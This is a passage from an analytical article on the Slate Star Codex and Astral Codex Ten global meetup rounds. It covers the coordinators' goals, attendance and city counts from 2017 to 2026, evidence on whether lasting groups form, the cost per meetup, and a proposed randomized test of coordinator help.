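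That estimate is an impression, and people with complaints against them are more likely to seek him out. Some of them may be innocent, and an innocent person has as much reason to want better rules. Skyler admits a deeper problem with his theory. It treats occasional loud complaints about a process as very little evidence that the process is bad, and a bad coordinator could make the same argument. Early on, he wrote down a method for limited self-auditing, but a check by someone else would be more convincing.

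A critic in the comments argued that people who can't handle conflict shouldn't run meetups, even if nobody else will. Skyler answered that most organizers can at least choose a place and bring snacks, and that a typical bad meetup is just inconvenient and dull. He wouldn't give up ten average meetups to prevent one like that. He compared his aim to improving a spam filter so that it lets through half as much spam. His answer is persuasive for a meetup of a dozen people in a park, where little usually goes wrong, but less so for an overnight event with a hundred strangers.

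More careful fact-finding might not settle many disputes. Mingyuan (2026), in *Community misconduct disputes are not about facts*, argued that the two sides rarely disagree about what happened. They argue over the character of the accused and the accuser, and over how much the accusation matters. Because a person's whole place in the community seems to be at stake, people may keep quiet about lesser harms for fear of ruining someone's life or facing harsh scrutiny themselves.

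Small groups can sometimes avoid that kind of trial. In his reply to jenn, Skyler said that an organizer with a dozen people in an apartment can stop inviting someone simply because they make the evening much less fun, without having to decide whether that person deserves a place in the wider community. He added that this probably applies less as a meetup gets bigger and more official, so it is least useful for an event like his own megameetup.

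## What the coordinators reported and what the figures show

The rounds get people to turn up, though most meetups are small. It is much less clear how often the rounds start groups that last, or how much the coordinator contributes beyond the blog's publicity. The coordinators and Alexander have also wanted different things from the meetups, so the same figures can look like success or failure.

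### What the meetups are for

Mingyuan took up the question on LessWrong in February 2018, after interviewing members and organizers of eight rationality groups and collecting anecdotes from dozens more. She had started a group herself a year earlier and found she had no goal beyond starting it. Some groups wanted to practise reasoning, and others just wanted to spend time with like-minded people. She thought that was fine, but she worked on meetups because they seemed to have produced people and work that had perhaps made human extinction slightly less likely.

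Attendance is a poor measure of progress toward that goal. In her account, a group might draw in people who had only read the blogs, keep members motivated, send them to workshops, or lead them to move to the San Francisco Bay Area and work for organizations there. One or two meetups are sometimes enough to make a person quit a job and move across the country. She could count a group as a success even if it closed because its keenest members kept moving away.

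She had also tried to make the Slate Star Codex meetups more reliable by taking responsibility for them herself. This didn't work very well, because she still depended on local organizers to answer her. *Meetup Theorizing*, a collection of her posts, dates her involvement in global coordination to 2017, before Alexander gave her a title in 2019.

Her goal had become more ambitious by the time of *Meetups as Institutions for Intellectual Progress* (mingyuan, 2019). She compared meetups with the circle of early twentieth-century physicists, who read each other's papers and exchanged letters, and with the Junto, Benjamin Franklin's discussion club. People talked at meetups but rarely produced anything that others could build on. Members far from the Bay Area felt that real progress was for an elite who lived there, and groups didn't hear about each other's discussions. She wrote that dozens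 of groups must have discussed Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch" with no net progress.

She offered $100 to anyone who wrote up a meetup's discussion and posted it on LessWrong, up to once a week per group. She also planned a Facebook group for attendees everywhere, because more than 80 percent of respondents to one of her surveys wanted a way to communicate with other groups. Another idea was a default topic each month, so that many groups would discuss the same thing at once.

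The most damaging objection came from Bendini, an organizer outside the main hubs who agreed with her. He had stepped down because his meetups provided so little value, and he thought most attendees were content with low-effort social groups. If so, paying for write-ups wouldn't change much. *Meetups*, a later LessWrong post that discusses his comment, also found it fairly common for people to come just to hang out, but it relied on one conversation and some vague impressions. In Mingyuan's survey, however, many respondents were dissatisfied that their groups only ever did unstructured socializing. Both accounts could be right, because people who answer surveys about meetups probably want more from them than the average attendee does.

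Other commenters worried about central direction. ChristianKl, from the Berlin group, said that choosing topics centrally would take agency away from local groups, and that his group did rationality exercises rather than discussing topics. Yoreth feared that if every group followed one strategy, nobody could discover that it was a mistake. Mingyuan answered that groups like Berlin's were doing fine and could ignore her. She was trying to help the rest of the hundred or more groups, many of them in places where it was hard to keep a regular meetup going.

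Vaniver questioned whether repeating old discussions was a waste, since members come and go and can't all have read the same things together years ago. Mingyuan accepted this, but still wanted people to write down new ideas when they had them.

*The 'Meetup Writeups' Experiment* (mingyuan, 2019) collects meetup notes, including some from Kansas City and Austin. According to a commenter who had read its terms, the offer ended in March 2020 because of the coronavirus, so it had only about six months to change anyone's habits.

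Alexander's goal of getting readers to try a meetup, and some of them to come back, is easier to achieve. The early reports have figures on both parts.

### The first round, in 2017

Slate Star Codex's *SSC Meetup* (2017) reports that Alexander's reader survey found seventy cities with at least ten people looking for a local meetup. He began by asking for a volunteer in each.

Mingyuan wrote the analysis, *SlateStarCodex Meetups Everywhere*, with help from deluks917, who had the idea of collecting the results. Meetups took place in 65 cities, and the 43 with data had between 3 and about 50 attendees, with a mean of 16.7. On average, turnout was about half the number of people who had said in the survey that they were interested, twice what Alexander expected. Mingyuan suspected that the meetups without data had gone worse, so the true average was probably lower.

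Of the 43 cities with data, 25 (58 percent) had at least tentative plans to meet again. Across all 65 cities, the share could be as low as 38 percent, if none of the missing ones had plans, or as high as 72 percent, if they all did. A tentative plan is weak evidence that a group will last. Almost every organizer said attendees were interested in future meetings, but few had anything concrete.

Existing rationality groups hosted about a fifth of the meetups. Some drew as many as 20 newcomers and others drew none. Only two groups reported how many newcomers came back, and at best 17 percent returned for the next meeting. Two groups are far too few to generalize from, but they measured retention directly, which the 2019 report did not.

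Retention may have been low because the newcomers weren't looking for a rationality group. Half of the blog's surveyed readers said they did not identify with LessWrong. One organizer worried that people with a shared LessWrong background would dominate the conversation and put off newer fans. Another thought that frequent meetings would create a core of devoted regulars whom outsiders would find less welcoming.

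### The 2019 round

Alexander's retrospective on Slate Star Codex covers many more meetups. Organizers planned 111 and reported that 81 took place. Alexander didn't know whether the other 30 had happened.

Total attendance was 1,476, or about 18 per reported meetup, but a few large meetups raised the average. Boston had 140 people, New York 120 and Berkeley 105, together a quarter of the total. About twenty meetups had five people or fewer, thirty had five to ten, and another thirty had more than ten. The typical meetup was therefore much smaller than the ones Alexander saw on his tour. Turnout was also hard to predict. Boston's organizers used a prediction market to estimate it and were still off by a factor of two.

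Attendance was about 2.3 times that of a city's usual meetup. It was 6.1 times the usual at the meetups Alexander visited and 1.6 times at the rest. These numbers are rough because many organizers had only a vague idea of their usual attendance and many cities had no usual meetup. The 1.6 figure is the better guide to an ordinary round, in which nearly every group gets a listing but no visit from Alexander.

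Alexander also tried to find out whether groups had gained members. For the 40 meetups with data, the number of people who joined a mailing list averaged 77 percent of the group's previous regular attendance, or 58 percent where he hadn't visited. He found it implausible that one event had nearly doubled the size of the groups, and he didn't know how many of the people who signed up would start attending.

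If new signers came back at the 2017 rate of 17 percent, a group of 100 would gain 13 people, not 77. The true number may be higher, because people who leave an email address are probably keener than the average newcomer. Alexander said he would probably survey organizers again the next year and might learn then how many people had stayed. The pandemic began a few months later, and it is unclear whether he ran the survey.

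Many of the meetups felt superficial to him because people talked about their jobs or a favourite post and then went home, though lots of attendees seemed to enjoy them. Cities with rationalist group houses had much stronger communities than cities that only had good meetups. The houses may have strengthened those communities, but close friends are also more likely to move in together.

In the comments, one reader said their local group grew quickly after it went from one meeting a week to two. If strangers need frequent contact to form a community, two advertised meetups a year can bring in new people but are not enough to form one.

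### Cities per round

The number of cities is the only figure available for most rounds, and it mainly measures how many people volunteered to host. *Meetups Everywhere 2022* has the highest count, 205 cities, and Astral Codex Ten's *Meetups Everywhere 2023* has 183. The archive entry *Alex* lists a post called "Spring Meetups In Seventy Cities", apparently from 2022, so Skyler's first spring round was probably not the blog's first since the move to Astral Codex Ten.

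| Round | Cities | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2017 | 62 | Scheduled on Slate Star Codex; 65 held meetups |
| Fall 2018 | 85 and one ship | Final figure; Slate Star Codex first listed 77 |
| Fall 2019 | 111 | Meetups planned; organizers confirmed 81 |
| Fall 2021 | 170 | Listed |
| Spring 2022 | About 70 | Title of the post |
| Fall 2022 | 205 | Listed |
| Spring 2023 | Over 80 | Listed |
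| Fall 2023 | 183 | Listed |
| Spring 2024 | Over 80 | Listed |
| Fall 2024 | Unclear | |
| Spring 2025 | "Over a hundred and eighty" | Alexander's phrase |
| Fall 2025 | "Over a hundred and eighty" | Same phrase |
| Spring 2026 | "Over a hundred and eighty" | Same phrase |

The last three figures are less reliable than they look. The fall 2025 post by Screwtape and Alexander and the spring 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten open with almost the same paragraph, so Alexander evidently reuses the text. He may have left the number in from an earlier round without checking it.

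If the figures are right, the spring rounds more than doubled between 2024 and 2025 and are now as big as the fall rounds, although Alexander intended them to be "smaller". If he copied the phrase, the spring rounds may still be at 80 or 100 cities. Counting the entries in each list would show which is true.

The fall rounds, which have better figures, stopped growing after 2022. Fall 2023, Skyler's first fall round, had 22 fewer cities than Mingyuan's last. Interest may not have fallen, because volunteers could now choose between two rounds a year.

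The listings also don't prove which meetups took place or which groups still exist. Thirty of the meetups listed in 2019 were unconfirmed, and San Francisco was missing from the spring 2026 list even though its group still existed.

### Attendance under Skyler

Attendance in the public spreadsheets of past meetups ranges from the organizer alone to about two hundred people. Skyler estimates offhand that about 5 percent of meetups draw no one, which would be nine in a round of 180 cities. Only two of the 81 meetups reported in 2019 were that empty, Montreal with zero people and Medellín with one. Organizers may not bother to fill in a survey when no one else comes, so 5 percent is plausible.

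The spreadsheet is partly a warning to volunteers. A reader said on Astral Codex Ten that nobody had come to their meetup in Bloomington, Indiana, a couple of years earlier. Skyler had a record of six people in Bloomington in 2021, but said that attendance rises and falls and that he or his predecessor might have made an error. He wrote that the best way to find out whether a city has readers interested in a meetup is for someone to try holding one.

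A meetup can also succeed in drawing people and still do nothing for growth. Leipzig's in spring 2026 had three regulars and no newcomers.

Small meetups can be as valuable to attendees as large ones. A reader on Astral Codex Ten who had been to a three-person meetup in Europe and the San Francisco one found the small one far better. It was their first chance to meet anyone with similar interests. The organizer who sat alone in Medellín commented on the Slate Star Codex retrospective that he had a great time reading a book in a coffee shop. A couple of weeks later, another reader in the city contacted him to ask about the "meetup group", and they got along well.

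Besides headcounts, Skyler has collected data through the 2023 census and a survey about ACX Everywhere meetups, which a comment on Astral Codex Ten linked to. Answers from the same groups over several years would be the best evidence on whether the rounds work, particularly if they included groups that have since closed. Outside praise is weaker evidence. Slime Mold Time Mold introduced its August 2026 interview with Skyler by calling ACX's community exceptionally strong and the meetups one of its pillars, but a community can be strong for reasons that have little to do with the rounds.

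### Whether the rounds start lasting groups

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum claims that many groups started in these rounds. Some did, including one in Northampton, Massachusetts, which began in the 2018 round and was still meeting about every other Saturday in August 2026, despite a dip during the pandemic. It usually gets four to six people, though its largest meetups, typically held during a round, get seven or eight. A Phoenix group that started in the 2021 round was about to hold its fifth meetup in October 2022.

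Alexander similarly reported in Slate Star Codex's *Meetups Everywhere 2019* (2019) that some groups had "stuck around or reported permanent spikes in membership" after the 85-city round of 2018, but he gave no number.

There could well be "many" lasting groups. If only one in ten of the 170 meetups in fall 2021 had led to one, that round alone would have produced 17. But the known examples can't show what share of meetups led to lasting groups, because groups that lasted are easier to find. Northampton still posts events, while a group that met twice in 2018 and stopped leaves little trace. Bloomington may be such a case, if the record of six people in 2021 is right.

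A city's repeated appearance on the lists doesn't show that it has a lasting group either, since a different volunteer could host a single meetup there each year. A better test would be to take every city that had no group before a given round and check, one and two years later, whether people were meeting there between rounds without the blog's help. The coordinator already has the organizers' email addresses, so he could collect most of this information with a short survey. He would have to follow up with organizers who didn't answer, because they are the most likely to have stopped holding meetups.

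### The blog's publicity and the coordinator's work

Even if the rounds start many groups, that doesn't show what the coordinator adds. In the 2019 figures, attendance rose by more than half in cities Alexander didn't visit, which suggests that his publicity has a large effect on turnout. Skyler's work is very unlikely to affect turnout as much, since most attendees never deal with him.

Publicity can also produce a large round without a professional coordinator. Escaping Flatland (2026), a post on Henrik Karlsson's blog of that name, announced its readers' first round of meetups, in 47 cities and 22 countries. Readers had been looking for each other in the blog's chat. Escaping Flatland's *Meetups in July and August 2026* (2026) describes how volunteers filled in a Google Form by a deadline and a second post listed the meetups. Slate Star Codex's first round, in 62 cities and 16 countries,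 worked in much the same way, with volunteers posting their details in the comments.

The timing supports the same conclusion. The fall rounds grew from 85 cities in 2018 to 205 in 2022, and the twelve-month salary grant came only in October of that year. The fall rounds show no sign of growth since then. But Mingyuan was already doing the job for most of the time between 2018 and 2022, perhaps with pay, and the blog's audience may have grown too. So the figures are evidence that a full salary isn't needed to get 200 volunteers, but not that the rounds would happen without a coordinator.

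The number of cities may also be the wrong measure of what the money achieves. Advising organizers and hearing complaints would help by keeping groups going after an organizer leaves or by preventing bad incidents, and neither effect can be seen in a list of cities.

The cost per meetup is modest if the recent counts are right. At about $130,000 a year, two rounds of 180 cities each work out to roughly $360 per listed meetup, or $20 per attendee if the 2019 average attendance still holds. If the spring round had only 80 cities, the cost would be $500 per meetup. These figures overstate the cost of the rounds because they include all of the coordinator's time, not just the time spent on the rounds. They also don't show how many meetups would have happened anyway.

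To find that out, the coordinator could vary the help while keeping the publicity the same. Every first-time organizer would get the usual listing. A randomly chosen half would also get a call before the meetup, help finding a second organizer and another call a month later. Skyler could then compare how many in each half were still holding meetups a year later.

One round would probably be too small. With sixty first-time organizers, thirty in each half, it would reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise in survival from 40 to 75 percent. Four rounds would be enough to detect a rise from 40 to about 58 percent. The experiment still wouldn't measure what the coordinator does for established groups or the value of having someone to take complaints to. But it would test the help most likely to turn a single meetup into a group, and it wouldn't require Alexander to leave any city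 off his list.
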